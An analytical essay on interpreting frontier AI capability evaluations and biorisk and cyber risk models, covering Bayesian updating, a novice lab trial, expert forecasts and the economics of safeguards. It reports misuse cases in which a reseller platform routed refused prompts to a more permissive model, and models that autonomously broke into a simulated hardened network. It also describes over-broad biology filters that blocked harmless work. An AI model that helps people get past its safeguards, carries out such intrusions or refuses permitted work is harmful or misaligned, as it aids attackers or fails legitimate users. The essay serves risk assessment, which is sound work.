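| Practical knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | Below | Below |

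The results in the third column are mixed, but the last column shows that all the models fell on the same side of the human score in every comparison. Comparing the agent with human scores therefore couldn't distinguish it from models that OpenAI had already released without High safeguards. The raw scores helped only a little, since the agent did better than any earlier model on the faulty procedures but no better on virology.

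SecureBio did find a difference. It chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. If the questions were all equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though the evidence is limited. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too. These results suggest that the agent was better at finding obscure information, which would give a novice some help but far from all they would need.

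Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They reported an average success rate of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 for the tasks they tried. Experts can spot a bad answer and ask again, so they could have reported much the same score whether or not the agent was good enough to guide a beginner. Their warning about errors that cost months of work is more useful, because a model that could reliably coach beginners would make fewer such errors. The warning counts against the capability, though not decisively, since the experts also worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

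OpenAI had described its earlier models as on the cusp of the High level, so a reader might have started at 40%. Given how little the tests distinguished the agent from those models, a guess of 0.8 for *f* gives the tests fairly generous weight. The posterior is then 45%. The series of small gains that OpenAI cited is a reasonable cause for concern, but it mostly bears on the prior.

### What the ratings of Mythos 5.1 show

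The automated tests relevant to CB-1 were even less informative by the time of Claude Mythos 5.1. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic counted a score as notable if it matched the expert average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs this test, and under the old version Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, by 0.59 to 0.56. These gaps are too small to show which model is more dangerous, and all three models are far above the expert average.

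On two longer virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. A score of 0.79 would have been almost the same evidence as 0.81, so a reader learns more from the scores than from knowing only which thresholds the model passed. Similarly, the researcher who commented on Opus 4.5 noted that Anthropic's staff survey tested for a majority view, although even a quarter of staff saying that the model could replace a junior researcher would be substantial evidence that it could.

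Anthropic also asked outside experts to develop scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it provides rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might give. The biology experts' median was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0. Those three ratings average 2, though none of the three experts rated the model a 2.

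Since the scale measures help to experts, these ratings don't establish whether the model has CB-1 capabilities, which concern people with basic training. Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. Beginners mostly belong to the second group, which is a reason to doubt that a high rating for helping experts means a novice would succeed.

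For CB-2, which concerns replacing world-leading specialists, the ratings are more directly useful, because no expert has yet given any model a 4. This is more reassuring if the panel is large. Suppose each expert, judging independently, had a 30% chance of giving a 4 to a model with CB-2 capabilities. The chance that no expert would give that model a 4 is 34% with three experts and 3% with ten. A 10% prior that a model has the capabilities would then fall to about 4% after three ratings below 4, and to 0.3% after ten.

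The experts' ratings may not be fully independent. The experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the finished model. If so, every rating was too low for the same reason, and adding experts wouldn't fix that. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

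Outside researchers who assessed the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They mainly criticized how much the finding depends on the subjective judgments of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. They also objected that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, though it had brought in outside evaluators for other risks.

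The reviewers also questioned a test in which models predict and design RNA sequences. Anthropic had scores from 57 skilled people who had spent up to three hours on it, and the reviewers estimated that these people's resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. Mythos 5.1 still beat the 75th percentile of the human scores on average, and one of its runs beat the best person at prediction. A bigger budget might have raised its scores, but Anthropic already treats a strong score on this test as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. The test had already failed to rule out that ability, and a higher score would have given the same result.

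A small study can easily mislead in both directions, as an exercise on crop disease shows. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise.

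The exercise was too small to establish this, though it may be true. There are ten ways to pick two teams out of five, so even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would have produced that ranking one time in ten. No ranking of the teams could have reached the usual 5% standard of significance, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The exercise also can't show how large the gap would have been without the model, because no group worked without it. The nearest thing to a comparison is that seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

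### A direct demonstration

Testers can get much closer to the real task in cybersecurity, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did. The network's design had gone through a security review, according to the accompanying report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

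*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. If its true success rate under those conditions were below 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. A model that couldn't break into a network like the one in the test would hardly ever do so by luck. Even if the probability of a lucky success, *f*, were as high as 0.01, one success would raise a 10% prior probability of the capability to 92%.

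GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also matters because OpenAI had assessed that model as High in cybersecurity but not Critical, so a strong model below the Critical threshold did not pass. One such model can't establish a precise false-alarm rate, but it is more evidence than the biology questions provided, since the older models and ChatGPT agent were never on different sides of a human score.

The result also matches the wording of the threshold. Under OpenAI's second condition, a model reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Breaking into Zero Energy is a large part of that ability, whereas answering virology questions is a small part of making a weapon.

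However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network in this demonstration and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is close to proof that the underlying model can break into a hardened, unwatched network from that starting point. It is good but weaker evidence about a company whose staff might notice the intrusion and stop it. It doesn't measure what a stranger could do with the public product, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

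Tests are most informative while some models still fail them, because the results can show that a model has improved and still leave room for it to fail. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that it finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used cyber challenges at several difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any at the elite level. The difficulty labels aren't perfect, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges than on the hard ones.

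A failed rule-out can be strong evidence that a model has a capability, without demonstrating it, if weak models seldom cause false alarms on the test. This is the case when comparable recent models fell short of the test's threshold, the new model clearly beat it on tasks that include most of what makes the real job difficult, and testers have good reason to think that the model hadn't seen the answers.

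OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August probably met some of these conditions. Its results were preliminary, but they showed significant advances, outside the range of a process that had recently placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. A reader who started at 20% and guessed *f* was 0.2 would have moved to 56%, well before OpenAI published its direct evidence. The same statement about a model that had only beaten a saturated quiz would have justified almost no change.

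Developers could help readers make this distinction in biology without running anything dangerous. For each mark a model beats, they could list the earlier models that also beat it. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent, so readers can tell that those marks didn't distinguish it from earlier models.

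## From capability to harm: what a risk model may assume

An AI model that can help a beginner make a virus leads to an epidemic only if someone tries to make one, gets past the model's safeguards, receives help that makes a real difference, completes the physical work, and then causes damage on a large scale. To put a figure on the danger, such as the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, researchers estimate these steps and combine them in a risk model. Whether the AI has the capability is only one input, and in biology it may not be the most uncertain one.

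*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model begins with the number of people with various kinds of training. Righetti then estimates what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did.

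Without AI help, an estimated 89,000 people could do it, and the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% each year. Righetti then supposes that AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. Under that assumption, the number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1%.

Eleven times as many people could do it with AI, but the risk is only seven times as high because most of the newcomers are less likely to try. Righetti guesses that about 0.3 in a million capable biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience would try in a given year. For capable people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, Righetti guesses 0.06 in a million, which is double the rate assumed for the same group without AI. Nobody can measure these rates, and the 90% range for the final figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

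### Who tries, and what gets past the safeguards

History is a weak guide to how often people will try. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because even fifty years without an event would only show that the yearly chance is probably below 6%, several times higher than Righetti's estimate of that chance with AI help.

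AI companies can see some attempts directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases concern biology. They all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It was worried because the scientists hid who they were and did research that could also serve a weapons programme. One was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals.

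The cases are good evidence that people with laboratories and dangerous viruses want help from AI. They are not evidence that beginners are trying to start epidemics. They also can't show how common any of this is, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases. Anthropic describes them as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked research efforts that routinely evade its controls.

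Anthropic's automated filter blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that resold access to AI models, and the platform's developer responded by sending refused prompts to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

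The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also allowed most of the work in two toxin cases, because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

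A risk model with a single probability for "gets past the safeguards" would be too simple, because the chance depends on who is asking, what they ask for, and which other models they can use.

In one case outside biology, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise, but as far as Anthropic knows, useful help with the software did not give them a working weapon.

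Cyberattacks have no such physical step, and Anthropic can document real damage from them. A Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A risk modeller needs to know how much the group would have stolen without AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on the physical work in biology comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody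 taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant could finish three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

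Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three-quarters. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

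The same result is more informative in percentage points. The counts give a difference of −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +7. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, had defined the laboratory half of the dangerous AI coach as a ten-point rise in the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus like influenza. That rise is outside the interval. The trial used a different virus and mostly undergraduates, so it doesn't test that definition exactly, but it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not meet it.

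There were also signs that the AI helped a little. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

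AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus.

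The participants' experience suggests why so little of this carried over to the laboratory. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it. People who used the AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

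Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, get around safeguards or avoid the police, as a real attacker would, and they practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one virus through from start to finish. But a determined attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks. The biggest limitation now is the age of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it is very little evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year later.

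### What experts forecast

Nobody can run a trial of the last step, so estimates of the whole chain rely on judgment. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments by early 2026.

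The experts also considered a world where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their median estimate for that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most capable models also had to stay closed and be protected against prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

OpenAI's o3 had already met the test condition by April 2025, although most of the experts did not expect that until after 2030. Either AI has improved faster than they thought or a high score means less than they thought. The Active Site trial is some evidence for the second explanation, because o3 was one of the models in the trial and people who could use it did not complete the work more often. An expert who learned that this explanation was at least partly true would have good reason to lower the 1.5% estimate,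 so o3's score alone does not establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

The institute later checked how much the trial changed people's minds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including forecasters with strong records, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median prediction was that 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with it would finish. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

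Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. The change may have been small partly because the forecasts also covered accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which don't depend on whether AI can coach beginners.

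Parry and colleagues also asked how more worrying trial results would affect the risk of an outbreak. If 25% of people with newer models finished the tasks, against 5% without AI, the median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants finished, it would be 1.3%. Respondents disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

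### Combining the numbers

Suppose a modeller has an estimate of the yearly risk with the capability and another without it, but doesn't know whether the capability is there. The overall risk is a weighted average of the two:

risk = *b* + *c*(*h* − *b*)

Here *b* is the baseline risk if the capability is absent, *h* is the risk if it is present, and *c* is the probability that it is present. The part in brackets is the extra risk the capability would add, which the formula weights by *c*.

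A failed rule-out raises *c* from a prior of 10% to 18% if half of all weak models also fail to be ruled out. If *b* is 0.3% and *h* is 1.5%, the risk is then 0.3% + 0.18 × 1.2%, or about 0.52% a year.

| Probability of the capability (*c*) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 18% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 0.90% |
| 100% | 1.50% |

A modeller who reads "cannot rule out" as "has the capability" sets *c* to 1 and gets a risk almost three times too high. One who reads it as "nothing found" sets *c* to 0 and gets a little over half of the right figure. For anyone who accepts the inputs, both are arithmetic errors, even if they sound cautious or level-headed.

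The baseline needs some care too, because the institute's 0.3% was the experts' overall forecast and already includes whatever chance they gave to AI becoming dangerous by 2028. If a forecaster thought that chance was 10%, an overall 0.3% would mean 1.5% with the capability and about 0.17% without it. Using 0.17% as the baseline in the formula gives 0.41% instead of 0.52%.

Parry and colleagues' figures suit the formula better because they include estimates both for a trial that finds a large uplift and for one that doesn't. The medians are 0.3% if only 5% of people finish and 0.7% if AI raises the rate to 25%. With *c* at 18%, the formula gives 0.37%. Righetti's figures, which cover only lone attackers, give about 0.3%, twice the baseline.

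### Where the calculation goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to enter a precaution into the risk model as a fact. A developer that treats an AI model as past a threshold has made a decision about safeguards, and usually hasn't estimated *c*. A modeller may still want to know how bad things would be if the capability were there, and can report the result for *c* = 1, labelled as such. The problem comes when modellers add caution at every step without labelling it, because the margins multiply. Doubling each of five factors to be safe makes their product 32 times larger.

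A subtler mistake is to misread what *h* is conditional on. The institute's 1.5% is the risk given a *test score*, and an expert who gave that answer had already considered that a model might get the score and still be no use to a beginner. Once a model has achieved the score, the 1.5% applies as it stands, and multiplying the extra risk by 18% would count that doubt twice. The 0.52% above illustrates the arithmetic but would be a poor estimate of the actual risk.

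Righetti's 1% is different because it assumes that a trial has already shown the ten-point rise. A modeller who used it for a model that had only done well on a virology quiz would be applying no discount. The two figures therefore need opposite treatment, even though both seem to mean "the risk if AI gets good at biology".

Experts may not always distinguish a test score from the ability it is meant to indicate. In the 2025 study, the median risk given the test score was 1.5%, higher than the 1.25% for a world where AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. If the score mattered only as a sign of that ability, no value of *c* could produce this result, because a weighted average of two risks can't exceed the larger one. Perhaps the experts thought that a high score also meant more help for trained scientists. The difference may also be noise, since medians from 46 people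 are not very precise.

Leaving safeguards out of a risk model can matter as much as getting *c* wrong. With *b* at 0.3%, *c* at 18% and *h* at the experts' 1.25%, the risk is 0.47%. If *h* is instead 0.4%, their estimate for a world with all the protective measures, the risk is 0.32%, and almost all of the risk above *b* disappears. But a developer can't take credit for the whole reduction, because it can protect only its own models and can't make DNA companies screen orders. According to CSIS, an updated US framework for this screening was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

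Anthropic's chikungunya case also complicates the choice of baseline. If a new model refuses a request and the attacker can take it to an equally capable but less protected model, the baseline should include that other model's help. The new model then adds little risk, even if it certainly has the capability, and strong safeguards on it remove little risk.

Finally, modellers can mistake a score for a probability. *FUSE* uses an AI judge to grade how usable a model's harmful answers are on a 100-point scale. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of harm. The judge grades only the answers a model gave, so the score leaves out how often the model refuses, and the test does not cover physical work. The judge also scored answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. *FUSE* therefore uses the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Subtracting 18.4 points would not turn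 a score into a probability, because it would still be a grade for a piece of text.

The same goes for the ratings from 0 to 4 that Anthropic collects from experts who plan scenarios with its models. A rating of 2 doesn't mean that an attack is half as likely to succeed as it would be with a model rated 4.

### How published models handle these problems

The most detailed published attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks they launch in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Human experts estimated these quantities for one of the models, and AI systems playing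 the part of experts estimated them for all nine.

This work avoids several of the mistakes above. The baseline is a world in which AI can't solve even the easiest of the test tasks, so it excludes the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers also encourage experts to infer what broader abilities a model with a given score would have. The experts' estimates are therefore risks given a score, and users shouldn't discount them again for doubt about what the score means. If the score itself is uncertain, a user can enter a range of scores with a probability for each.

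Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have got around the safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. They state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable for estimating how bad unrestricted use would be. But the results are not an estimate of the risk from a protected commercial product, because attackers would first have to get past its safeguards.

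The two SaferAI papers also describe the score differently. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI that solves a given task more than nine times out of ten. In the cyber paper, the input is the hardest task an AI can complete in a single attempt. A model that succeeds once may be far less reliable than the experts imagined, which would make the estimated risk too high.

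For the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

Others can drop these conditions when they summarise such work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study by Murray, in which experts estimated how likely attackers *with access* to a given AI would be to complete *one step* of an attack. The paper then calls the result a direct mapping from test performance to "real-world risk probabilities". To get from test performance to those probabilities, a modeller would still need the chances that someone attacks, gets access, and completes the remaining steps.

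A formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues quote, is the most explicit about *c*. It multiplies the probability that the capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and by the probability that the misuse causes harm. Anyone who fills in the first factor honestly has to treat "cannot rule out" as less than certainty. However, the formula gives the chance of harm through AI misuse without a baseline for the harm that the same people would have managed without AI, so it can overstate how much the AI adds.

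| Work | What its risk figure assumes about the AI | Safeguards | What a user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 1.5% | It has reached a test score | No condition set | Check whether the score still means what the experts thought |
| Righetti, 1% | A trial has shown a ten-point rise, and the AI can help plan an attack | No new ones | Apply *c* and allow for safeguards |
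| Murray and colleagues, cyberattacks | It has reached a test score | Attackers get around them all | Allow for safeguards |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Nothing; *c* is a separate factor | Part of the chance of misuse | Compare with the risk without AI |

None of these works sets *c* to 1 just because a developer could not rule out a capability. Righetti and the institute both use "if" to make their estimates conditional. A reader can easily lose that condition by taking the second number from a sentence like "the risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI crossed this threshold" and putting it next to a system card in which the developer treats the threshold as crossed.

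## Why developers add safeguards before the capability is shown

Developers who add safeguards to a model when they are unsure of its abilities are making the same kind of choice as a cook who throws out chicken that sat on the counter overnight. The cook doesn't have to believe the chicken would make anyone ill. It cost a few dollars, and food poisoning can keep someone in bed for a week, so a small chance of illness is reason enough to throw it out.

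Let *C* be the cost of a safeguard, and let *L* be the loss it would prevent if the model has the capability. The developer pays *C* in any case, but the safeguard prevents *L* only if the capability is there, which has probability *p*. The expected benefit is therefore *pL*, and the safeguard is worth having when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a safeguard costs 2% of the loss it would prevent, the developer should add it whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%. The developer can therefore be right to add the safeguard even if it thinks the model is 95% likely to lack the capability.

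*L* is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because usually nobody attacks, and the safeguard wouldn't stop everyone who does. Suppose the capability would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If one developer's safeguards would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a government values each life at $10 million, *L* is $1 billion a year. Safeguards that cost $20 million a year are worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%.

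The company pays for the safeguards, though, while an epidemic would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. A company that counted only a tenth of the loss would wait until the probability reached 20%.

When a developer adds safeguards, an outsider can infer only that the developer's probability that the model has the capability passed some threshold. That probability might be 3% or 95%. Developers don't usually state *C* or *L*, so the outsider doesn't know the threshold either.

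A low threshold also makes it harder to justify leaving safeguards off. Suppose a test clears half of all weak models but catches only 80% of capable ones. If a model had a 10% chance of being capable before the test, it still has about a 4% chance after being cleared. That is above the 2% threshold, so the developer should still add safeguards. The test would have to catch about 91% of capable models for a clear result to justify leaving them off.

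### The reasons developers give

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the protections on Claude Opus 4 in Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan said. He said the model was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule the risk out, so the company wanted to lean towards caution.

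Kaplan also gave a reason to think *L* is large. He said most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID killed millions. He also had some positive evidence about *p* from trials graded by biosecurity experts, in which Opus 4 helped novices with weapons tasks significantly more than Google search or earlier models did. This suggests that Anthropic's probability was well above the bare minimum, but a significant improvement can still be too small to let a novice build a working weapon.

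Another reason is to prepare for later models. Anthropic had expected since its previous release that it might soon need the stronger protections, and it wanted to develop and test them before then. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that the company had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on models such as o3, which it rated below the High level, and had used the experience to fix problems in its human review process.

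Such practice lowers how likely it must be that a model has the capability before a developer should add a safeguard. If the safeguard costs 1 and the practice is worth 0.5, the net cost is 0.5 and this threshold falls from 2% to 1%. If the practice is worth more than the safeguard costs, the developer should add the safeguard even to a model that certainly lacks the capability.

OpenAI also wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. It admitted that its assessments depend on assumptions about weapons-making that are hard to test, but said it was acting early anyway because of the stakes.

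A month later, OpenAI justified its precautions for ChatGPT agent partly by arguing that small gains can add up across releases.

For example, five successive models might score 80, 86, 92, 98 and 104 on a scale of real help to novices, where the High level is 100. A developer that asks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the one it already sells will answer no every time, because each gains only 6 points. The fifth model will then pass the High level without any safeguards. The developer should instead compare each model with the last one it had good grounds to consider safe.

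This is a good argument against treating a small gain as proof of safety, but it doesn't show which model passed the threshold. Nobody can read the real scale, so the developer would have much the same reason to protect the third model as the fifth. The argument also depends heavily on the starting point. If the scores started at 30 rather than 80, they would take twelve releases to pass 100 with the same steps.

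### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had added its 2025 protections at a reasonable cost. Such protections also inconvenience users when filters block harmless work. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would catch some harmless requests, and that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. The safeguards affected biologists more than the average user. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions the product handed to a weaker model was comically broad at times.

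*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these false alarms. Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Making a filter more precise lowers *C* without changing *p*, so the loosening does not imply that Anthropic had found the model less dangerous.

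Safeguards also burden the company's own staff. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Filters that resist determined attackers need work from many departments with other priorities, and staff have to deal with customers' complaints and requests for exemptions. Karnofsky is fairly unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

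Stronger measures cost far more, so justifying them takes a higher probability that the model has the capability. The costs below are invented, and the prevented loss is 50 in every row.

| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping more detailed records of use | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Filtering dangerous requests | 1 | 2% |
| Selling only to vetted organisations | 10 | 20% |
| Pausing development | 40 | 80% |

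A developer who sees a 10% chance that a model has the capability should therefore filter requests but not pause. In practice, a pause might prevent a larger loss than a filter would, which would justify pausing at a lower probability, but the four measures would still rarely require the same amount of evidence.

Anthropic faced this problem with the next set of protections in its old policy, which people generally understood to require security against attacks by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development or taking a similarly drastic step. He also doubted that pausing alone would help while the evidence was unclear, because outsiders would mostly see it as a false alarm.

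### Why the question stays open

Once safeguards are on, a developer has less reason to find out whether the capability is present. Suppose the developer puts the probability of the capability at 20%, and safeguards again cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50 if it is present. If the developer had planned to leave the safeguards off, a study that gave a certain answer would be worth up to 9.8, because there is a 20% chance it would lead the developer to spend 1 and prevent a loss of 50. If the safeguards are already on, the same study can only save their cost, and only if it shows that the capability is absent. It is then worth at most 0.8, about a twelfth as much.

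Even 0.8 is generous, because by the time a slow laboratory trial ends, the developer will probably want the safeguards for a stronger model anyway.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it either showed that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or added the stronger safeguards and checked that the model didn't need still stronger ones. Anthropic took the second route with Opus 4 and spent the next nine months improving the protections. Karnofsky then wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

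In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic warns that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also says it may skip expensive investigations, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

Knowing whether a model has the capability matters much more to everyone else than to its developer. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. A company can justify a precaution when there is a 2% chance that the model has the capability, but that chance gives a government very little reason to require the same precaution across a whole industry. Governments could pay for the studies, since they would gain from the answer even when the developer wouldn't.

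### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think developers exaggerate danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of AI as an existential threat is a form of hype. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour.

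Others think companies are under pressure to understate risk instead. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate protections. A company with a product ready to sell therefore has a reason not to find it too risky. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, confirms part of this. He writes that the company's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressures" as it worked through what the next thresholds would demand.

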